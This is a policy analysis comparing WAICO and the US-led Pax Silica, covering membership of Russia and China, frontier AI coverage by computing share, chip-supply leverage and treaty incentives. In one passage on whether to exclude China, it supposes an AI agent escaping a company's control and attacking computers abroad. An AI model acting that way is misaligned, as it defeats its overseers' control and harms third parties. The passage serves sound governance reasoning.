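WAICO does much less for Russia's supply of technology. Membership lifts no sanctions, and the chips Russia can still get come mostly from or through China, which was selling to Russia before WAICO existed. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service argues that membership will make Russia more dependent on Chinese technology (SZRU's *Beijing Offers Countries of the Global South an Alternative* (2026)). The service has an interest in embarrassing Moscow, but its argument is sound. Russia has hardware from 2021 and a model built on Qwen, so it will be a customer on WAICO's platform at least as often as a supplier.

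Russian officials seem to be sensitive about this. In September Zakharova said that China had created the platform and Russia had supported it, according to Mamonova's *Захарова: Россия и Китай будут тесно взаимодействовать в области ИИ* (2026). The day before, the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia does not see itself as China's junior partner. Of the four readings, the wish to escape isolation probably best explains Russia's own conduct. If that reading is right, we would expect Russia to be competing for posts in the Secretariat and using WAICO meetings to attack sanctions.

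### Is a dangerous user better inside?

The last reading is the most common defence of admitting states that others fear. It has four premises:

1. Russia could do serious harm with AI.
2. The organisation asks something of its members that would reduce the harm.
3. Russia is more likely to comply as a member than as an outsider.
4. Membership doesn't make Russia more dangerous, for example by giving it better technology.

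The first premise is clearly true of military AI. The second is currently false, because WAICO doesn't inspect anyone and excludes military systems. The third therefore doesn't apply, since there is nothing to comply with. The fourth is uncertain, because civilian training and open-source software can also help an army.

Russia's membership in the treaty banning chemical weapons is a useful comparison. In September 2017, international inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed nearly 40,000 tonnes of declared stocks, a major benefit of its membership. Less than six months later, according to the British government, Russian agents used an undeclared nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury, England. Membership therefore worked for the weapons inspectors could count but did not stop Russia from hiding others, and an AI body without inspectors could expect only that failure.

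The argument would be much stronger for an organisation that required members to report serious AI accidents or open their data centres to visits. In WAICO's case, it would gain support if the Russian government reported an AI incident that it would otherwise have concealed. Putin has said that incidents involving AI have multiplied, as Mironov also reports, so Russia should have some to report.

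### Should a body exclude aggressors?

Opponents of Russia's membership can reply that, whatever the benefits, a seat gives a government standing, and a state that invades its neighbour should lose some of it. Buchanan and Keohane's standard doesn't resolve this objection, because its condition on serious injustice applies to what the institution does, and Russia carried out the invasion, not WAICO.

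One difficulty is who would decide. Russia can veto any finding against itself in the Security Council. The General Assembly is a more neutral judge, but a rule based on its votes would also have applied to the United States. The Assembly condemned the American invasions of Grenada in 1983, by 108 votes to 9, and Panama in 1989, by 75 to 20. Anyone who would bar Russia from WAICO on this ground should accept the same rule for the United States and the groups it leads.

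It seems more defensible to adopt a narrower rule, under which a state could belong to WAICO but not chair a working group on safety while it refuses to discuss how it uses AI in a war. There is a similar precedent at the UN. In April 2022 the General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council, whose work Russia's conduct in Ukraine directly contradicted, but Russia kept its seat in the Assembly. WAICO's Council could probably adopt such a rule under its own rules of procedure.

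Three other signatories raise similar problems. Belarus let Russian troops invade Ukraine from its territory. UN sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme came back into force in September 2025, although China and Russia dispute their validity. Human Rights Watch reported soon after Myanmar's 2021 coup that the authorities had Huawei cameras with facial recognition in the capital. WAICO presumably accepted a signature from the military's side, whereas the overthrown government's ambassador still held Myanmar's UN seat through 2025.

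The underlying problem is that WAICO has open entry and no rule about what members may do with the help they receive. If Russia left, WAICO would still have to decide whether to teach Myanmar's police to use computer vision. Russia's membership makes the problem more visible and more serious because Russia is by far the strongest military power of the four.

### What it costs the other members

Governments can sit in a Council with Russia without breaking sanctions, as they do every day at the UN. The difficulties begin when WAICO transfers money or technology.

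Russia's membership could make some WAICO-related payments difficult because of American sanctions. If a Kenyan hospital found GigaChat on WAICO's platform and tried to pay for support in dollars, the payment would probably fail, because the seller, Sber, has been on the American blocking list since April 2022. Any bank that helped would risk trouble with the US Treasury. Since December 2023, the Treasury has been able to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system for handling transactions that support Russia's military industry, and many Chinese banks became slow to process Russian payments afterwards. Russia's annual contribution to WAICO could also be awkward for a Shanghai bank to process. American rules exempt the official business of named organisations such as the World Bank and the Red Cross, but WAICO would have to ask for an exemption from a government that wants to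 limit Chinese influence in international bodies.

Joint research poses a different risk. Members can easily share open-weight models, because American export controls generally don't cover published software, but sharing a data centre is harder. If a Malaysian university gave Russian researchers remote access to its Nvidia chips through a WAICO project, the United States might respond by restricting sales to Malaysia, which already requires permits for re-exporting American AI chips. Members could avoid most of this risk by keeping Russian institutions out of projects that use controlled hardware. But a Russian delegate could then fairly complain of the discrimination that WAICO exists to end, and the Secretariat would need legal as well as technical staff.

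### Could European states join?

Three European countries have already joined WAICO, if Belarus, Serbia and Georgia are counted as European. Nothing in WAICO's treaty prevents members of the European Union from joining, and Russia's membership is not a legal bar either. The closest precedent is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded. Britain, France, Germany and Italy joined it in 2015, a year after Russia annexed Crimea, even though Russia was to be the bank's third-largest shareholder.

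EU countries would now find it harder to join WAICO. In October 2025 the EU banned the supply of AI and high-performance computing services to Russia's government, so a French laboratory that offered a course through WAICO would have to make sure no Russian officials enrolled. The EU's AI Act also limits how freely EU countries can agree to different AI rules elsewhere. Countries such as Poland and Estonia would object to any step that treated Russia as a normal partner. Observer status would avoid some of these problems, because an observer can attend and argue without funding joint projects.

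The bank is also an example of how to keep such members. In March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion, it put all its activities relating to Russia and Belarus on hold. Russia kept its shares and its vote, and the European members stayed. WAICO could similarly suspend a member's projects without ending its membership, if two-thirds of the Council voted for it.

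## Whom do the groups led by the United States and its allies admit and leave out?

The United States decides whom to invite into Pax Silica, whereas WAICO's treaty lets any state apply. China is outside Pax Silica because the group's main purpose is to make other countries less dependent on Chinese supplies. Qatar is in, but Canada was still outside after the group's second summit in June 2026, so neither democracy nor an old alliance fully explains who gets invited. The older Western bodies set out their entry rules in writing, many of them about values, and have done more work on frontier AI.

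### Who is in Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025, according to ITIF: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates also took part in the launch, and that Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD sent guests. India joined in February 2026, the week it hosted the AI summit in New Delhi. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* later counted 15 signatories, and MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported ten more in the last week of June, which fits ITIF's total of 25 for August.

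The EU also signed up to Pax Silica that week. The European Commission expected the initiative to create opportunities for European business and contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty". The Commission had just adopted a plan to strengthen Europe's own chip industry, so it evidently sees Pax Silica as adding to that industry rather than replacing it.

Taiwan's status is unclear. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, so the 25 signatories ITIF counts are probably the 24 countries and the EU, with Taiwan taking part but not signing. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips, and Pax Silica could hardly secure AI supply chains without them.

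Nobody has published criteria for joining. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune argues for choosing members by what they contribute. American companies design the best chips, but they depend on Taiwan for manufacturing, South Korea for fast memory, the Netherlands for the machines that print circuits, and Japan for specialty chemicals. The Gulf states have energy and capital, and Australia and the Nordic countries have minerals. Among the less obvious members, Argentina has lithium, Kazakhstan has uranium, and Greek companies own one of the world's largest merchant fleets.

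But the pattern doesn't explain who is missing. Bean reports that critics call the membership inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Canada mines uranium and nickel and attended the launch as a guest, but it spent much of 2025 in a trade dispute with the Trump administration. A country therefore seems to need both something to offer and decent relations with the White House. A government that thinks it was unfairly left out can only ask the State Department to reconsider.

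### What the members promise

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page and a half long, and its main verbs are "affirm", "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek". It includes no deadlines, budgets, votes or permanent staff. The signatories intend to cooperate on screening foreign investment, protecting sensitive technologies and building trusted data centres and cables. They want to protect private investment from "overcapacity and unfair dumping practices". The text doesn't name China, but these are standard American complaints about Chinese industry. The signatories also "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology.

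Pax Silica's more specific commitments are in separate agreements between the United States and individual members, an arrangement Bean calls "hub-and-spoke". In the Philippines, for example, the United States is planning an industrial park for AI supply chains. Pax Silica is only partly multilateral in Natorski's sense, because its common text has little detail and the Philippines' terms can differ from Qatar's.

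In November 2026 ten members went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United States. The declaration describes two kinds of asset that members should protect, which Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) summarises as sensitive technologies, including software, materials and know-how, and critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications. The ten also proposed five working groups on topics from innovation policy to the security of AI systems.

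The EU was not ready to sign the declaration on AI supply chain security. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from a Chinese news site, relays reports by the Financial Times and Euronews that some EU governments found the definitions too broad and feared that Washington could use vague terms to press allies into new restrictions. They had some reason to worry, because in January 2025 the Biden administration had proposed limits on chip exports that treated some EU countries worse than others. The Trump administration withdrew that plan before it took effect.

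The two sides even disagreed about the phrase "super intelligence", which the Americans wanted in the text. A footnote in the final version explains that for some participants it means artificial intelligence. According to the same reports, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the Commission were expected to sign within days. The declaration would still contain no common list of controlled technologies and no binding rules on exports to China.

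### The AI Opportunity Statement

Thirty-five countries signed the AI Opportunity Statement on 25 June 2026, during the second Pax Silica summit. At least ten of them must be from outside Pax Silica, even if every member signed. According to ITIF, the statement covers wider access to AI, faster development and use, and better digital infrastructure. MLex reports that the signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, told the summit that governments should approach AI mainly "through the lens of opportunity", The National reported.

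This statement is the closest American counterpart to WAICO. Both offer AI access to countries that have little of it, and the statement came three weeks before the WAICO signing in Shanghai. But the statement commits governments to less and offers them less than WAICO's treaty, which lists addressing risks among its purposes, at least on paper, and promises members a vote.

Whether it is sensible to prefer growth to regulation depends on the AI system. If a bank in Costa Rica uses a chatbot to answer customers, most of the benefits and the harms from its mistakes fall within Costa Rica, so its government can reasonably decide how cautious to be. But a frontier model that helps someone attack hospitals could do damage anywhere, so a government that regulates its developer lightly also puts other countries at risk. Most countries have no frontier developers, so for them the statement is mainly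 about systems like the chatbot, while for the United States it is about both kinds.

Pax Silica's text is non-binding, so it does not override its members' laws. Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Sweden all belong to the group and remain subject to the EU's AI Act.

### Supply chains or frontier AI?

Neither text governs frontier AI. The Pax Silica Declaration mentions "frontier foundation models" once, in a list of eight parts of the supply chain that also includes minerals and transport. The signatories treat a model as something to sell and protect, and they don't ask its developer to test it, report accidents or stop training if something goes wrong.

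Pax Silica could still affect frontier safety in two ways. First, it could prevent the theft of advanced models. The San Francisco Declaration's definition of sensitive technology presumably covers a model's weights, and a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Second, its members could use their control over what developers need. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some people have called Pax Silica a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply. The members could impose real conditions on developers by selling advanced chips only to data centres that accepted safety tests, but none of the texts contains such a proposal.

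The United States can restrict access to frontier models without Pax Silica, and it has done so. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national", The National reported. The order covered citizens of Britain and Japan as well as those of China. It came in the same month as the AI Opportunity Statement and is hard to reconcile with the promise to give trusted partners access to the full range of technology. Helberg defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models, saying it protected America's partners from attack. That may be a good reason for the restriction, but the American government was making a decision about other countries' safety.

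### Older bodies and their entry rules

The first Trump administration stayed out of the planning for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a values-based body, until May 2020. That month, the administration's technology chief, Michael Kratsios, presented joining as a way to counter China's use of AI, so rivalry with China was part of the American interest in GPAI from the beginning. GPAI merged its work with the OECD's in 2024. It mostly produces research and advice, and places no duties on frontier developers.

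In June 2019 the G20, which includes China, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. The content of the principles was evidently not the obstacle to cooperating with China, although governments can easily endorse principles that nobody enforces.

**The G7 Hiroshima Process.** The G7 is closed to new members, but in 2024 Japan started a wider "friends group", which 49 countries and regions joined at its launch. They support the G7's code of conduct for AI developers but had no part in writing it. The code asks companies to test advanced systems before and after release, report serious incidents and protect model weights. Since February 2025, companies have been able to publish reports through the OECD on how they follow the code, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to do so. Nobody independently checks the reports. Still, unlike Pax Silica, the code addresses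 the right companies on the right subject.

The Council of Europe's AI convention was open from the start to the Council's members and to 11 other countries that took part in drafting it, including Canada, Japan and the United States. China and Russia could join only if every party supported inviting them. The convention is the only treaty among these Western instruments, but it had not entered into force by the end of 2025. To do so, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

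Even in force, the treaty would do little about frontier AI. It leaves out national security, as well as research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and use it in its own laboratory largely outside the treaty. Each state also chooses how to apply the treaty's principles to private companies.

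The founding members of the **network of AI safety institutes** in November 2024 were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and Britain became its coordinator. To join, a country mainly needs a public body that can test AI models. China is not a member, although since February 2025 it has had a rough equivalent of such a body, an association of research institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes.

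The network's institutes do what the texts above mostly only recommend. In 2025, for example, they jointly tested how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. Their access to the newest models depends largely on the companies' cooperation, and they can't stop a release. But a shared method for testing models is useful even to countries outside the network, and the members lose very little by sharing it.

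### China at the summits

The AI summits are the best evidence of what happens when Western governments invite China, because the guest lists and agreements varied from summit to summit. The table includes the Paris Call, a declaration from a separate meeting France held in November 2026.

| Text | Main content | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | Signed | Signed | Signed |
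| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Work towards shared risk thresholds | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Refused | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access and voluntary cooperation | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Testing, shutdown mechanisms and incident reports | Did not sign | Took part, did not sign | Signed |

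Britain's decision to invite China to the Bletchley Park summit was controversial. Liz Truss asked Rishi Sunak, her successor as prime minister, to withdraw the invitation. Sunak replied in effect that a serious AI strategy had to involve all the leading AI powers. China sent a vice-minister and joined 27 other countries and the EU in signing a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

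On the second day, though, a smaller group of governments, without China, met AI companies to agree on testing models before release. The host had separated talks about shared dangers from work that might reveal what the newest models can do. China's presence on the first day did the others no obvious harm, since the talks revealed little that was secret, but the benefit was modest. Six months later a Chinese representative attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not sign the statement, although a Chinese company, Zhipu, signed the voluntary safety commitments for developers.

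The United States and Britain, which had done the most to start the summits, refused to sign the statement in Paris, while China signed it. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation and against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. It did not list China's signature among its objections. Leaving China out would probably not have won over either government, because both disliked the content.

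More than 80 countries, including all three in the table, endorsed the declaration in New Delhi. It relied on voluntary projects and wider access to AI, and Bean notes that it emphasized demand for skills and education in the Global South. India hosted a meeting open to China and joined Pax Silica in the same week.

Only the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations have the signatures of the United States, Britain and China, and neither required much of the signatories. Agreements without all three were also weak. China did not sign the Seoul statement, which was still voluntary, and the United States and Britain did not sign the weak Paris statement of 2025. The change of American government in January 2025 also accounts for some of the pattern. Five texts are too few to separate its effect from that of including China.

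The Paris Call is the most detailed of the five on frontier AI. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, among them Bahrain and Sierra Leone, and nine companies. The signatories plan a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public store of test methods. Developers commit to disclosing known risks and having a way to shut models down, even during training and internal use. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers.

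*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed the declaration, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Companies can evidently join an international agreement that their own government stays out of, so a group can include some American companies without having the United States as a member. However, those companies can leave as easily as they joined. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said that the declaration lacks teeth, and the signatories set no common limit on risk.

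### Should these groups leave China out?

Security is the best argument for leaving China out of Pax Silica. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, and in 2025 it restricted exports of several of them during its trade dispute with the United States. If Japan and Australia want to plan for the next restriction, they have to discuss which factories would run short first and where else they could buy. They can't sensibly do that with China present. Buchanan and Keohane's argument against giving every state a veto also applies here.

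The security argument for excluding China is weaker for accidents. If an AI agent escaped a company's control and attacked computers abroad, governments would want a warning from Beijing as quickly as one from London, and they would want Beijing to receive their warnings too. A warning can describe the signs of an attack and how to stop it without revealing how the model works. Security therefore justifies excluding China from some work, such as testing how to elicit dangerous abilities from a model, and including it in other work, such as sharing warnings about accidents.

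GPAI and the Council of Europe can appeal to their members' shared commitment to human rights, though members apply it unevenly. Pax Silica can't, because its declaration doesn't mention democracy or human rights. It describes an economic order based on trust, complementary technology and shared interests. Of the 20 countries that The National named as members in June, 16 are democracies, a far higher share than in WAICO. Kazakhstan, Qatar and the UAE are clearly not democracies, and Singapore's status is disputed. Since Pax Silica admits undemocratic countries such as Qatar, it can't be excluding China for being undemocratic.

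Exclusion might also push China to change its policies in return for access to chips or markets. China made similar concessions to join the World Trade Organization in 2001, agreeing over 15 years of negotiations to cut tariffs and change many laws. This worked because China wanted to join and knew what the members were asking for. Pax Silica has no terms of entry that China could meet, so exclusion gives Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips and gives the Chinese government little reason to cut subsidies.

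China's government objects to exclusion on principle. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that countries should not draw ideological lines or form "exclusive groupings" on AI (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*, 2026). *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and make Western companies lose customers.

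The commentary may be right about the costs, but most of them fall on Pax Silica's own members and on China. Governments often pay more for a safer supply, as China does when it subsidises its own chip industry. The newspaper's other claim, that a few countries cannot define AI governance for everyone, is more serious. It is a weak objection to an agreement between Australia and Japan on where to buy minerals, but it would be a strong one if ten governments used their control of the chip supply to decide which countries may build large data centres.

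Leaving China out of Pax Silica is defensible as long as the group deals with supply chains. It would become much harder to defend under Buchanan and Keohane's condition on benefits if the members started using the group to write safety rules for frontier AI, because rules that also covered Chinese developers would do far more good. The members would need another forum for that work. Governments are still talking to China elsewhere. On the day Mao Ning criticised exclusive groupings, she also described plans for the first in-person meeting between the presidents of China, Russia and the United States. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, which includes China, in 2027.

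### Pax Silica on the five tests

The 20 Pax Silica countries that The National named have about 2.4 billion people, or 30% of the world's population. India accounts for 60% of those people, so its arrival in February made the group far more representative. None of the 20 countries is in Africa. Most of the governments are accountable to voters, which counts in Pax Silica's favour under Buchanan and Keohane's standard. But the members don't vote on anything, and countries that might lose access to chips have no say in the group's decisions. WAICO does better on formal participation but worse on how well its members' governments represent their people.

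The group's main texts are public, and the State Department published the list of countries that signed the AI Opportunity Statement. But the group has no public procedure for admitting, refusing or removing members. WAICO doesn't list grounds for refusing an applicant either, but its applicants know that the Council decides and how many votes they need.

American administrative rules fill part of the gap when the United States spends money. In August 2026 the State Department invited bids for a system to verify AI-related cargo, starting in Panama. Applications closed eight days after the announcement, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). That left very little time for companies that hadn't heard about it in advance, particularly foreign ones.

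**How independent is Pax Silica from the United States?** Pax Silica has no voting procedure, and the State Department is organising its planned fund. If several members wanted every company that gets money from the fund to publish its safety tests, and Washington objected, the proposal would fail. On paper, WAICO's members are in a much stronger position in relation to China.

In practice, some members of Pax Silica have more power over the United States than others. The Dutch government licenses exports of the machines that chipmakers need, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that American data centres use. Both governments could use their own laws to set conditions on how customers use these products. The EU's footnote on "super intelligence" is a minor example of a partner getting what it wanted. Costa Rica has no comparable leverage, and because the group has no votes,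 it depends on larger members to raise its concerns.

The initiative has produced few results so far. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into the fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. The full sum would be about 1% of the cost of one advanced chip factory, so the fund needs private investors to have a meaningful effect. The cargo system capped awards at $50 million each, and in mid-November the outlet could not confirm that anyone had won one. Bean, who supports the initiative, also finds few tangible outcomes, though he praises a training programme with Stanford University.

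No developer is known to have changed how it tests or releases frontier AI models because of Pax Silica. Even on supply chains, the United States could probably have got much of the benefit from bilateral agreements alone. The working groups could offer more than bilateral agreements if members start sharing warnings about shortages or thefts.

**Does it answer to outsiders?** Bureaucracy Times could search American grant records, where it found a programme with an estimated budget of $0 that the State Department described as worth up to $50 million. A Senate committee has asked the department for a strategy covering Pax Silica. WAICO has no budget to examine yet, and outsiders have no obvious right to see one when it does. But the American checks mostly serve Americans. The National, an Emirati newspaper, asked Helberg about the order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models and got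 no reply.

The cargo system could affect companies in countries outside the group. It would use AI to assess the risk of shipments and speed up trusted ones. If it wrongly flagged an Indonesian exporter, the company could lose customers because of a programme its government never joined. Bureaucracy Times raises the question of how such errors would be corrected. The State Department could address this by giving foreign companies the right to see why they were flagged and to appeal.

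## Can a group govern frontier AI without the countries that build it?

No group could govern frontier AI without the United States, which has most of the leading developers and nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. A group without China could do much more, but Chinese companies publish powerful models that anyone can download, so the group's rules would often only delay a danger. Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica has any rules for frontier developers yet.

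### What governing frontier AI would take

A group that wanted to govern frontier AI would need rules on training as well as on release, because a company can use a model internally for months before selling it, and thieves can steal it during that time. Rules on training need a threshold that officials can measure. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Officials can check a number like this fairly easily, but it goes out of date as developers learn to build more capable models with less computing.

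Someone other than the developer would have to test each model, early enough to delay its release if the results were bad. The group would also need to define what counts as a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting one and decide who gets the report.

Rival governments would not trust each other to comply, so the group would need ways to check. Members could send inspectors to data centres, compare trade records, protect whistleblowers or track the chips themselves. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviews a researcher who studied location verification, which helps regulators work out where a chip is. One method is to time how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,500 kilometres away. This could expose a smuggled chip, but it wouldn't show whether the chip was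 training a banned model.

A state that broke the rules would also have to lose something, such as its supply of chips or its companies' access to other members' markets.

WAICO and Pax Silica meet none of these requirements, but WAICO will have a Council that may be able to adopt binding rules, and Pax Silica's members could punish a breach by withholding chips. The network of AI safety institutes that the United States launched runs joint tests, but it can't make a company hand over a model. The G7's code calls for developers to report incidents, and signatories of the Paris Call promise to be able to shut their models down, but both texts are voluntary.

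### How much of frontier AI each group covers

A group's coverage is the share of frontier AI development that takes place in its member states, and it is easiest to measure by computing power. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

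Some of that 18% is in WAICO countries, some in Pax Silica countries and some in neither. The table shows the lowest and highest coverage each group could have, assuming its other members have none or all of the 18%. The last column uses the Vals Index, a ranking of model performance. According to Chatham House, Kimi K3 ranked behind two of Anthropic's Claude models on the index in August 2026.

| Group | Lowest share of computing power | Highest share | Top three models |
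|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 10% | 10 + 18 = 28% | 1 |
| Pax Silica | 72% | 72 + 18 = 90% | 2 |
| United States and China | 72 + 10 = 82% | 82% | 3 |

WAICO is probably near the bottom of its range and Pax Silica near the top of its own, because Europe, Japan and the Gulf have many more AI data centres than most WAICO members, with Malaysia the main exception. If two-thirds of the 18% were in Pax Silica countries and a sixth in WAICO countries, Pax Silica would cover 84% and WAICO 13%.

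On those assumptions, Pax Silica would cover slightly more computing power than the United States and China together. But the ranking of models suggests that the group would still need China, because Moonshot AI reached third place although China has about a seventh of America's computing power. Three models are a small sample and the leaders change every few months, but a broader measure also shows that countries other than these two matter little at the frontier. Poleg, using another Epoch AI database, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models.

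China's share of computing power is also uncertain, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* put it at just over 5% at the end of 2025, counting only chips owned by Chinese companies and excluding smuggled ones. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by then. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so China would have about 12%. A May 2025 count of large computing clusters put China's share at 15%.

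These figures don't change the position of the United States, whose share is growing. Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), from Taiwan, reports that the United States took 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026. Ownership is even more concentrated, with five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Congress could therefore regulate most of the world's frontier capacity without any international group, and Pax Silica's other signatories add at most 18 percentage points to the share already subject to American law.

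### Leverage over other countries' developers

Countries without frontier developers could still influence frontier AI by restricting supplies that the developers need. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea provide other essential chipmaking supplies. In principle, these four could refuse to supply any developer that skipped a safety test.

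Such a refusal would work quickly. The world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, developers who received no new supplies for a year would have about 30% (1/3.3) of the computing power they would otherwise have had. After two years, they would have about 9%.

But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and all four economies would lose enormous sales. They could probably make safety a condition of supply if the US government agreed or didn't much mind, but they could hardly do it against American opposition, which is the case that matters for a group without the United States.

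The European Union has a different kind of leverage, because its AI Act applies to American companies that sell in Europe. A company might accept European tests to keep 450 million potential customers. It could also release a weaker model there, or delay the release, and keep training as before. Control over market access therefore gives a government more influence over products than over what happens inside a laboratory.

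### When does joining pay?

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied pollution treaties that no higher authority can enforce. Such a treaty lasts only if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. The same problem arises for AI, because a state that slows its own developers makes other states safer but puts itself at a disadvantage.

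Suppose six identical states each host a frontier developer. A state that adopts strict safety rules loses 5 units from slower development but makes each of the six states, including itself, 2 units safer. The table shows what one state gets, depending on how many of the other five have adopted the rules.

| Other states with the rules | Stays out | Joins | Joins, and members share an extra benefit |
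|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

Without the extra benefit, a state is always 3 units better off staying out. If the other five have joined, for instance, it gets 5 × 2 = 10 as an outsider and 6 × 2 − 5 = 7 as a member. Yet each state gets 7 if all six join and nothing if all six stay out.

A rule that the treaty takes effect only when three states have joined helps a little. Once two have joined, a third gets 1 unit if it joins and 0 if it stays out, because there is then no treaty, so it joins. A fourth would get 3 units by joining and 6 by staying out, so the treaty stops at three members. The six states then gain 21 units in total, half of the 42 they could have had. Barrett found that in models like this, a treaty attracts many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more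 than states would achieve without a treaty.

A benefit that only members share, such as advanced chips, can change this. In the last column, that benefit is worth 1 unit to each member for every other member. A state still does better by staying out if there are fewer than three other members. It does equally well either way with three, and better by joining with four or more. A treaty that took effect at five members would therefore attract a sixth, and no member would want to leave.

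The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, took effect only after at least 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and it restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Velasco and colleagues credit its success partly to its clear scope. Barrett gives more of the credit to the trade restrictions. That explanation also fits the model better, since a clear scope doesn't stop a state from leaving the cuts to others.

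WAICO's treaty can take effect once any three states ratify it, even if they account for little frontier AI. A threshold based on computing power would be better, but it would have to be very high to require China's ratification. The United States alone would meet a two-thirds threshold, and all countries except China would together reach 90%. Negotiators could instead name the states that must ratify, as the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests does. That treaty lists 44 states and has never entered into force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

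The benefit also has to be one that members can safely withhold, such as chips. Members can't safely withhold warnings about accidents, because a Chinese laboratory that misses a warning might repeat the accident and harm them too.

Barrett's basic model may also not fit some AI risks, because it assumes that each additional state makes everyone a bit safer. If a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, rules in five states would do little good while the sixth had none. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett compares problems like this to a chain with a weakest link. The last state then has a strong reason to join, since it would get 7 units by joining and nothing by staying out. Getting started is harder, because no state wants to join until it is confident that all the others will too.

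The case for including China depends partly on which model fits. If the main danger is the total number of accidents, a group with most of the world's developers can prevent most of the harm, but if the danger comes from whichever developer is least careful, a group that leaves out one major developer may prevent very little.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models make the weakest-link problem worse. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, is a file of about 2.8 trillion numbers that anyone can copy. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. Moonshot can't do any of this with copies that other people run, and those people can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards.

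A group of states without China could require developers to make their models refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. Even if American and European companies complied, attackers would switch to a downloadable Chinese model if it were nearly as capable, and the rule would stop only those who didn't look for an alternative. The companies would also complain that they were losing honest customers to a competitor with lower costs. Chinese models already compete with theirs. Alibaba's Qwen models have almost a billion downloads, according to a South China Morning Post report that Chatham House cites.

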